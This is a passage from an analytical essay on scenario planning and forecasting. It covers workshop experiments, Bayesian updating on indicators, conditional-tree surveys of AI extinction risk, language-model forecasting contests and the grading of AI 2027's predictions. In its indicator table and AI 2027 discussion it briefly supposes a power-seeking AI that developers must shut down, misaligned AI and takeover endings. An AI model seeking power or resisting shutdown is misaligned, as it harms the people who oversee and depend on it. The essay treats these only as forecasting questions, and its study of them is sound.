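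Before the workshop, the experts recommended for or against each of a list of investments, such as new rail lines, and rated their confidence. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different scenarios, balancing the types of organisation in each group. Each group spent the morning on one scenario. Its members divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. They answered the original questions again, then met the other groups, discussed all the scenarios and answered a third time.

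At the port, 69.5% of the judgements about 15 investments had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence rose only from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 is certainty. At the state department, 55.1% of the judgements changed, and the experts were highly certain of 46% of them both before and after. Some people became more confident and others less, so the workshops did not eliminate overconfidence or generally worsen it.

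A single scenario had a clearer effect. At the port, 63% of changed judgements about investments that were useful in the expert's assigned scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For wasteful investments, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so the experts' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the pattern. However, each group had voted on which investments counted as useful shortly before its members answered the questions again, so some may simply have wanted to be consistent with their votes.

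The experts also became more willing to keep their options open. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 types of infrastructure, both before and after the workshop. The share choosing the least flexible way, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share choosing one of the more flexible ways rose from 12% to 23%. This is the strongest evidence in the study that scenarios can affect a decision in the way their advocates hope. But the significance test treated all the answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 before the workshop and 13 after it. The questionnaire also included a description of how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at what the organisers wanted.

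None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. People who answer the same long questionnaire twice will change some answers even if nothing happens in between, so the study cannot show how many of the changes came from the scenarios. It also doesn't show whether flexibility was the better choice, since keeping options open usually costs money and a region that badly needs a bridge may be better off building one.

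### Which outcomes researchers measured

The studies that found benefits measured the width of ranges, confidence, framing bias, how people rated their own decisions and preferences for flexibility, but not forecasting accuracy. Tetlock did measure accuracy, and the foxes became less accurate after working through scenarios. A fair comparison would need many forecasts that people could check within a few years, but scenario planners usually choose questions that take decades to settle.

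Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that a large forecasting tournament gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario group learned to identify drivers, question assumptions and consider best and worst cases. Collins counts the tournament's training as a rare success in overcoming bias. However, the scenario group also learned to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which prevents the error that Tetlock's foxes made. The training therefore does not show how scenarios alone affect accuracy.

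Researchers are also unsure why scenarios have an effect. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to correct another. In his account, vivid stories make neglected futures seem more likely through the conjunction fallacy, which reduces people's confidence in the future they expect. Derbyshire and colleagues report that neither Phadnis's study nor a similar experiment of their own found this. These results count against the idea but do not settle it, because Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in yes-or-no recommendations rather than ranges for uncertain figures.

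### Why scenarios help some people and mislead others

These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of a scenario depends on what somebody believed before. Suppose three managers estimate the probability that their industry will look much the same in ten years, and the true probability is 70%. The first manager says 95%. A scenario workshop makes other futures seem more likely, so the manager lowers the estimate to 70%, which improves the expected Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21.

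The second manager starts at 70%, which is already right, but the same workshop lowers the estimate to 45% and worsens the expected score to 0.27. The third, who like the first starts at 95%, finds every alternative absurd and keeps the same estimate.

| Manager | Before | After | Expected Brier score before | Expected Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but persuadable | 95% | 70% | 0.27 | 0.21 |
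| Well calibrated | 70% | 45% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Overconfident and stubborn | 95% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Tetlock's foxes resemble the second manager, and his hedgehogs resemble the third. Phadnis and colleagues found a similar pattern at the port. After working on one scenario, the experts changed 71% of their judgements overall but only 37% of those they had been certain about. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because experts who were already certain could not become more certain. Still, the gap suggests that scenarios often have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider.

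A workshop could therefore reduce overconfidence in one expected future while making people believe too strongly in the futures it describes. Researchers who measured only the first effect would judge the workshop a success. To detect both, they would have to ask participants how likely they consider the expected future, the described alternatives and at least one alternative that nobody described. If the described futures gained probability at the expense of the undescribed one, participants were responding partly to the descriptions themselves.

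Having several scenarios may make people more or less inclined to look for evidence. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* reports experiments in which people who came up with several explanations were more willing to delay action and look for information. It also reports evidence of an opposing effect, in which having several good explanations made more data seem unnecessary. A planning team with four polished scenarios could easily feel that it has already considered all the possible futures.

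### Details as examples

Defenders of detailed scenarios have a good answer to the arithmetic at the start of this section. They treat each story as an example of a broader class of outcomes and do not expect its details to come true. The class can be likely even if every story in it is very unlikely. If people could lose control of AI in 200 separate ways, each with a 0.2% chance and no overlap, the total chance would be 40%, even though any given story would almost certainly be false. *AI 2027* took roughly this position in accepting that most of its details would be wrong.

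A vague story would also be less useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong. They think scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set limits on its probability. Anyone who gives the earlier five-step story a 5% chance must give a government takeover at least a 5% chance. This is a strong argument against calling a takeover impossible.

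The defence works if the author defines the class in advance, clearly enough that others can tell which outcomes belong to it, and estimates its probability separately from the story. Shell's planners partly did this in 1972, when they described a family of supply disruptions, so the embargo counts in their favour even though they got the date wrong. An author who defines the class only afterwards can claim success after almost any outcome.

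A scenario's ending must also stay the same when its details change. A reader of *AI 2027* could ask whether the race would still happen if China failed to steal the American model, or if OpenBrain's rivals were only a month behind. If the story reaches the same ending after most such changes, its details are examples of how that ending could come about. But which of *AI 2027*'s two endings happens depends on one committee's decision, so neither can represent most of the futures that might follow.

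Even a well-defended story favours outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people overrate such outcomes compared with equally probable ones that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose a plan for an AI treaty has ten steps, each 95% likely given the earlier ones. The plan has about a 60% chance of success, through a single story with ten believable steps. The other 40% is split among ten different stories of failure, one for each step, none with more than a 5% chance. A team that writes up only its most likely story will leave out all ten failures.

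### The first story and the most vivid one

People's estimates also tend to stay too close to the first figure or idea they consider, which is called anchoring. In a scenario workshop, the anchor could be the story participants read first or the one they remember best. Phadnis and colleagues avoided giving everyone the same anchor by starting each group on a different scenario. They also gave every scenario its own brochure and video, so none was much more vivid than the others. They analysed the direction in which judgements moved using only answers given before the groups met, so the analysis does not show whether hearing the other scenarios removed the influence of the first.

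Readers of AI scenarios rarely get such balanced treatment. *AI 2027* has characters, monthly events and a date in its title, while many of the alternatives exist only as a paragraph in a critique. The scenario's authors already had median dates later than 2027, but a reader who starts from the title may adjust too little and regard 2032 as very late. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The AI Futures Project sensibly responded by offering a prize for competing scenarios, though a scenario that fewer people read will do little to change the date readers start from.

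With language models, organisers can easily give every scenario the same length and quality of writing, including the dull one in which little changes. They could measure the effect of order by randomly splitting readers into two halves, giving each half the same scenarios in opposite orders, and asking everyone for the probability of the same outcome. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 100 readers in each half would usually be enough to detect a gap of about ten points between their average answers.

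## Turning scenarios into questions that can be scored

Readers usually finish a scenario with some idea of how likely it is, even if its writers give no probability. Nobody can check these private estimates, but writers who state a probability may seem to know more than they do. Scenario planners and forecasters have argued for decades about which problem is worse.

### Should a scenario carry a probability?

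The case against probabilities grew partly out of failed attempts to calculate. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, describe the plan produced by RAND's first mathematical model of nuclear strategy. It was to overwhelm Soviet air defences with a fleet of ageing bombers that carried no bombs, because the United States lacked the fissile material to arm them. The model did not account for the pilots' lives. Frustration with such work helped turn Herman Kahn towards scenarios. Critics call the underlying danger false precision, because an exact figure makes a guess look like a measurement. For example, a team could seldom explain why it gave a story about 2040 a 17% chance rather than 12%.

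Other planners leave out probabilities so that managers don't prepare only for the most likely scenario. Suppose a company gives one scenario a 55% chance and another 5%, but the first would cost it €10 million and the second €1 billion. The expected losses are €5.5 million and €50 million, so the second scenario deserves more attention, though a manager who looked only at the probabilities would focus on the first. The forecasters' main argument for including probabilities is that managers cannot calculate expected losses without them.

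Scoblic and Tetlock use four RAND scenarios for 2050 to illustrate the problem. China is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding in them, and an official who has to decide how many warships to build can't prepare equally for all four. Forecasters also object that a good story can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy, and that nobody can correct them if the scenarios have no probabilities.

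Tetlock's research gives both sides some support. When political experts said they were certain an event would happen, it did so only 80% of the time, so stated numbers can mislead. But in a later tournament for American intelligence agencies, his best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. He could measure both results only because the forecasters had given numbers. For most scenarios, a rough range with reasons would avoid much of the false precision and still give critics something to check.

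### From a story to a cluster of questions

Even excellent forecasters cannot say whether China will "threaten American interests" in 2050, because nobody has defined what would count. Scoblic and Tetlock want every question to pass the "clairvoyance test": somebody who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. Whole scenarios nearly always fail this test, so the two propose forecasting their early signs instead:

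1. Write contrasting scenarios and work backwards from each one to the conditions that would produce it.
2. Turn those conditions into a cluster of short-term questions, or indicators, whose answers would help to tell the scenarios apart.
3. Ask skilled forecasters for probabilities and watch how these change.
4. As the answers arrive, revise the view of which future is emerging, update the scenarios and write new questions.

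Their sample cluster of questions for a triumphant China included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. Others were whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network would have a larger audience in Africa than Voice of America. If forecasters raised the chance of a Chinese takeover of the island from 10% to 20%, the American navy would have a warning before anything happened. One such change should not settle the debate about 2050, but if forecasts across the whole cluster moved the same way, that would be a reason to rethink strategy.

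Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's official growth rate for 2023 was 5.2%. These answers are weak evidence about 2050, because the events the questions asked about were unlikely even on the way to a triumphant China. A useful indicator is an event with a good chance of happening in one scenario and a poor chance in another.

Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the early 1960s. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that their version is better because precise wording prevents later disputes, and including questions that could disprove a scenario counteracts wishful reading of the news. These are good reasons, but the article does not report a trial of the method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried something similar. Its *Future Indices* describes Foretell, a pilot project that collected crowd forecasts on near-term questions to help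 policymakers weigh experts' broader predictions about technology.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Once an indicator has an answer, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each scenario:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / P(E)

Here S is the scenario, E is the indicator event, and P(E | S) is the probability of the event if the scenario is true. P(E) is the event's overall probability, which is the sum of P(S) × P(E | S) over all the scenarios.

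Suppose a team has two scenarios. In "Fast", companies keep building larger AI models and AI does most AI research by 2032. In "Slow", technical progress levels off and people still do most of the research. The team gives Fast a 30% chance and Slow 70%. Its indicator is whether, by the end of 2028, any company announces a training run with ten times the computing power of the largest one known at the end of 2026. The team thinks this is 80% likely in Fast and 20% likely in Slow.

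If the announcement comes, Fast's weight is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and Slow's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. These sum to 0.38, the overall probability of the announcement. Dividing each weight by 0.38 gives about 63% for Fast and 37% for Slow. If 2028 ends without an announcement, Fast falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%.

The team can also update its scenario probabilities before 2028. Its own figures imply a 38% chance of an announcement. If good forecasters say 60%, the team can use that to weight the two possible results, which gives Fast a probability of 0.6 × 63% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 42%. This works only if what the forecasters know doesn't change the 63% and 10%, which are the probabilities of Fast with and without an announcement. Otherwise, the gap between 38% and 60% is a reason to re-examine the team's starting figures.

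A second indicator of the same strength would raise the probability of Fast from 63% to 87%, provided the two were independent within each scenario. If that indicator were AI chip sales, though, the team would largely be counting the evidence from the training run twice. This is why Scoblic and Tetlock want clusters of varied questions.

### When the scenarios leave something out

Fast and Slow do not cover every future. Governments might halt AI development while it is still advancing quickly, or a war might destroy the chip factories. If the team sets aside 20% for "anything else" and shrinks the probabilities of Fast and Slow in proportion, the effect of the announcement depends on how likely that announcement was in the futures nobody described.

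| | Fast | Slow | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios, before the announcement | 30% | 70% | Left out |
| Two scenarios, after it | 63% | 37% | Left out |
| Three possibilities, before it | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| After it, if it had a 40% chance under "anything else" | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| After it, if it had a 90% chance under "anything else" | 40% | 23% | 37% |

After the announcement, Fast is 1.7 times as likely as Slow in every row, so the indicator is still a fair guide to which of the two the evidence favours. But a team that reports 63% for Fast when the right figure is 40% badly overstates its probability. The bottom row is quite possible, since a huge training run might frighten governments into a halt.

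It is hard to estimate how likely an event would be in a future that nobody has described. A team can avoid this problem by keeping a scenario for every combination of answers to a few yes-or-no questions, because exactly one combination must come true.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, used such combinations in a study of AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started from a distant outcome, AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and looked for earlier events that would change its probability. A conditional tree branches on whether each earlier event happens and gives the probability of the outcome at the end of every branch.

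The institute interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-term questions. In interviews of about an hour, each person estimated the risk of extinction and then usually named events that would raise that estimate a lot, working through dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. They had to believe each event had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewers noticed that people still tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events.

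Staff turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. For example, one expert had imagined AI systems locking many people out of some important part of their lives. The finished question lists thresholds, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a much shorter list. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few questions from the shorter list.

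McCaslin and colleagues measured how much of a person's uncertainty each answer would be expected to remove:

[H(U) − P(c) × H(U | c) − P(not c) × H(U | not c)] / H(U)

U is the outcome and c is the indicator. H measures uncertainty. For a probability p, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest when p is 50%. An event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if they think it almost certainly won't happen. In the invented example, the training-run announcement would remove about 27% of the uncertainty between Fast and Slow, much more than the real indicators did.

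| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel or the internet | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, specialists think a virus that could cause extinction is feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
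| By 2070, spending on AI is high but safety work lags behind | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters mostly valued evidence of actual harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had solved alignment. The experts initially put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, against 0.25% for the superforecasters. The ranking of questions is unreliable because each group had so few people. The voting and banking question ranked first among the 2030 questions largely because of one superforecaster, whose estimate of extinction would have jumped from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person, the question's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%.

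The superforecasters also rated popular questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The result is useful, but the platforms were not trying to find informative questions, and one of the popular ones was about language models playing chess.

The experts expected the questions about 2050 and 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, but the questions about 2030 to remove only 0.6%. Since they expect most of the evidence that would change their minds to come late, even a good set of early indicators of dangerous AI may leave worried experts and sceptics almost as divided as before.

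Seven superforecasters later estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four indicators. If all four happened, they would raise their estimated probability of extinction about elevenfold, and if none did, they would cut it by about 70%. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their starting estimates between the main survey and this exercise. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in the meantime or the effort of thinking through the scenarios could explain the increase. The second explanation would mean that the method itself changed the beliefs it was supposed to measure.

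The scores describe how much people expect to learn from the indicators, so they don't show that the indicators are good predictors. People may react differently once the 2030 questions resolve, and the institute could test this by asking the same forecasters again then. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question, four of the indicators and the links between them to the public.

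### Language models against skilled forecasters

Tracking dozens of indicators by hand is slow because someone has to reconsider every probability when the news changes. Language models could update the probabilities daily if their forecasts were good enough, and on short-term questions they now nearly match the best human forecasters.

Metaculus runs regular contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to search for evidence and give probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to show that either side was better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual people still took the top four places in the summer of 2026. A team of all 274 bots did much worse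 than the best ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points, so an organiser should choose a few good models rather than average all the available ones.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim and reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it calls the sample small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

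Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the forecasters on the leaderboard had scored worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the market price. A scenario team that invents its own indicator usually has no market price to give its model, so it should test the model on questions without one.

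### The venture tournament

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasters who had no market price to follow. The researchers took 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025 and removed the names and the sums raised so far. Language models read summaries of about 500 words and picked the more likely winner from every pair of projects. 346 managers each judged three of these pairs, and three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects. The researchers registered the predictions before the fundraising ended, so no model could have learned the results in training.

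| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing gives about 0. The best model clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Csaszar and colleagues also chose the best of about 20 models after seeing the results, and other models did much worse. In a second trial with 26 projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

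Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Averaging helps most when the rankings are similarly accurate and contain different mistakes, but here the investor's was much less accurate. The researchers only merged finished rankings, so people and models working together might still do better.

The managers' combined ranking was poor overall, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. Scenario planners often care most about a few extreme outcomes, so they should check accuracy on those separately. They also need probabilities, which this tournament did not collect. A model that always picks the right winner may still give inaccurate probabilities, such as 95% when the chance was 60%.

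### Checking for contradictory probabilities

The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study often committed the conjunction fallacy at first. To avoid it, their answers had to satisfy this rule:

P(U) ≥ P(c) × P(U | c)

Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, a warning event 20%, and extinction after the warning 10% breaks this rule, because the last two answers imply at least a 2% chance of extinction (0.2 × 0.1). The survey detected such answers automatically and asked people to revise them.

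The same check works for language models. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting models now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. He is an experienced observer and works with an AI forecasting company, but this is his impression, not a test result. A scenario team can easily test it by putting each question to the model in a separate conversation, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. If the model gives the figures in the Fast and Slow example but puts the announcement at 60% when asked about it alone, its answers conflict, because the other figures imply 38%.

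### What a good short-term score leaves untested

A strong record on questions about the next few months is good reason to trust a forecaster's probability for an indicator due in that time, but how far this extends is uncertain. Scoblic and Tetlock write that even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to distinguish from random guesses at three to five years. McCaslin and colleagues cite a later study by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some slow-moving political questions, although they were much less accurate than over two years. Transformative AI could arrive through sudden changes, so a result about slow ones is only limited evidence that experts can forecast it.

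A longer record would still not test the link between indicator and scenario. In the worked example, the team thought the announcement had an 80% chance in Fast and 20% in Slow. Suppose a rival team, which also starts from 30% and 70%, says 45% and 35%. Both teams then give the announcement a 38% chance overall:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.38

The two teams will get the same Brier score whatever happens. But after the announcement, the original team raises its probability of Fast to 63%, while its rival raises it only to 36%. Short-term scoring cannot show which team is right, because their disagreement can be tested only by seeing whether Fast happens. Even that will provide only one case, and checking a probability properly takes many.

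Nobody can score a conditional forecast of what follows a warning event if the event never happens, so a tree with 16 branches leaves at least 15 of them untested. Teams can partly make up for this by practising on subjects where many similar cases resolve quickly, such as baseball games, on which the institute has run a conditional-trees experiment. Good results there would show that people can reason conditionally, but not that they understand AI.

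### Does writing a scenario first improve a forecast?

Writing a scenario before making a forecast might make the forecast more accurate if scenarios help people notice relevant causes. Neither the conditional-trees study nor the venture tournament tested this. Csaszar and colleagues had every model analyse both projects before choosing between them, but they did not run a version without the analysis.

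Related experiments have mixed results. Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which business students who considered more factors made better predictions about Kickstarter projects, but those students may simply have been better forecasters. In a 2026 experiment they also cite, using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. The scenario training in the intelligence tournament is more directly relevant, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up.

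To test directly whether writing scenarios improves a model's forecasts, researchers could give it the same questions under three sets of instructions: answer at once, write scenarios first, or first list evidence at the same length as the scenarios. The third version is needed because extra thinking might help even when it doesn't take the form of a story. If the difference between two versions' Brier scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 800 questions would usually be enough to detect an average improvement of 0.01. A model could answer them all in an afternoon, but the researchers would have to wait months for the outcomes before they could score the answers.

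## Comparing past scenarios with what happened

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright graded the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and judged that fewer than half were good forecasts that came true in time. The figure was about 80% in computers and communications, but below 50% in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected pocket phones and home computers connected to the outside world, but they were wrong to expect human hibernation and artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

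Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because the underlying technology improved steadily for decades. That is encouraging for forecasts of the computing power behind AI, but a scenario also needs forecasts about governments and companies, whose behavior rarely follows such a smooth trend.

Vague items are hard to grade. One innovation on the list was some control of the weather or climate. Pilots were already seeding clouds to make rain in 1967, so a lenient grader could mark this item correct from the start, while a strict one might require something like stopping a hurricane.

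A later and larger retrospective left out vague predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky reports how the consultancy Arb Research scored several hundred predictions by three science fiction writers. Among those precise enough to judge, Arthur C. Clarke got 47% right, Isaac Asimov 44% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Counting the imprecise ones as misses would have lowered all three figures. Hit rates also don't account for difficulty. A writer who gets four right out of ten predictions that each had a 10% chance has done extremely well, while one who gets eight right out of ten near-certainties has done badly.

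### The pace multiplier

A yes-or-no grade throws away a lot of information about a dated story such as *AI 2027*. If a company reaches a predicted size in October instead of June, the prediction was wrong, but it was more useful than one that never comes true. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's own writers therefore gave their quantitative predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that events kept up with the story, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For something that has already happened, this amounts to:

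time the story allowed / time it really took

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Measured to the end of each month, the rise took 2.9 months in the scenario and 6.9 in reality, so the multiplier is 0.42. The graders' figure was 0.44.

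| Prediction | In the story | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October | 0.44 |
| Its annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Well below 1 |
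| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Two versions of the curve | Growth close to one version and slower than the other | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| How much AI speeds up software research | Steady growth from early 2025 | Similar growth from a lower starting point | 0.17 |

The last two rows depend heavily on how the graders set up the comparison. The writers' original time-horizon graph contained an error. AI progressed at 0.66 of the pace predicted by that graph, but slightly faster than in a typical run of the writers' model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027.

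Most of the shortfall behind the 0.17 figure for software research comes from a revised estimate of the starting point. In an invented example, suppose the writers thought AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and would make it 25% faster by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 0% and 12%. AI's contribution grew by 12 points instead of 15, which is a pace of 0.8. Measured from the original starting point of 10%, it grew by only two points, a pace of 0.13. Both figures are useful, but only 0.8 describes how fast AI's contribution changed.

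### One set of results, three grades

The graders concluded that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They got this by averaging within categories such as benchmarks and computing power, then combining the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, without grouping by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The difference arose because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 1.0 and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, averaged 0.5, the mean of all 15 would be (7 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 0.73. Weighting the five categories equally would give (1.0 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.60.

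The writers preferred averaging by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable that computing power will make their AI. This is a sensible reason, and the method gave the lowest of the three grades, which is to their credit since they were grading their own work. But the choice of averaging method changed the result by almost 20 points, so graders should choose the method before they see any results.

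In the story, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence fills 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times the story's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders put the takeoff at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, published alongside the scenario, Alexander suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, because most of the team had later medians. If that description was right, reality had about an 80% chance of being slower than the story, so the team should have expected a pace below 1. Such a result doesn't show that they were overconfident, and it is only weak evidence about whether their probabilities were good.

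The graders also went through the text sentence by sentence and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents appeared in 2025 and caught on among programmers but were not widely used as personal assistants. One clear miss was how close the race between companies would be. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, but the graders put the real lead at two months or less.

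Some of these successes were easy. For example, the story describes a company that trains its AI to follow a written specification, and the graders admit that this was already happening when they published. Other sentences could not be graded. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. This gap is serious because the story's ending depends on whether the AI shares its makers' goals.

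### The summer regrade

The February grade covered events up to the end of 2025, and it began to look outdated within weeks or months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that, over the previous three to five months, AI agents had improved at coding faster than the team had expected.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his forecast. They calculated that AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this point about 20 months after publication, since 20/0.75 is 27 months and 20/0.6 is 33. A 15-point difference in the estimated pace therefore moves the date by about half a year.

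The rise from 65% to 75% does not measure how much AI sped up, because the list of predictions had changed. The team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had a poor result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split its estimate of AI's effect on software research into one for public models and one for internal models. There are good reasons to retire old predictions, but a grader who wants to show a trend should also publish an updated result for the old list.

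The story did worse on politics. In it, the Chinese government is merging the country's AI companies by the middle of 2026, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this. OpenBrain's security can also stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees by then, whereas the graders doubted that Anthropic's or OpenAI's could. The story was closer on China's technical position. Its best Chinese models trail by about six months. One index put the real gap at about four months, though the graders suspected it was larger.

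Lifland and colleagues' largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly grown according to the survey they had picked. They wondered whether it was the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. One reader objected that the team mostly meets people who already care about AI, so the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. The objection is strong, because a team that looks for a better measure only when its prediction fails will gradually make its record look better than it is.

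### Five months ahead

In November 2026 the same group estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which they judged to be five months ahead of the scenario. The earlier grades of 65% and 75% measure how far AI had come along the scenario's path, so AI can be behind schedule on those grades and still be speeding up its own development more than in the scenario.

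The main evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. A simple way to combine the two figures is:

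1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The result is sensitive to both inputs. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9, and the same calculation then gives 1.3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data produced values from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5. METR suggested that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The 80% is a judgement, and METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

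Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions, but it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result also depends on which company is compared with OpenBrain. The graders used OpenAI for value and revenue in February, then Anthropic for acceleration in November. Switching is defensible because OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads. But the story describes one company that leads on everything, so picking the leader separately for each measure makes the story easier to match.

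The forecasts changed more than the evidence might seem to justify. In August the median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Three months later, everyone who wrote the update thought a stronger milestone, AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Lifland's August forecast had at least been wide, with a 10% chance of automated coding by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

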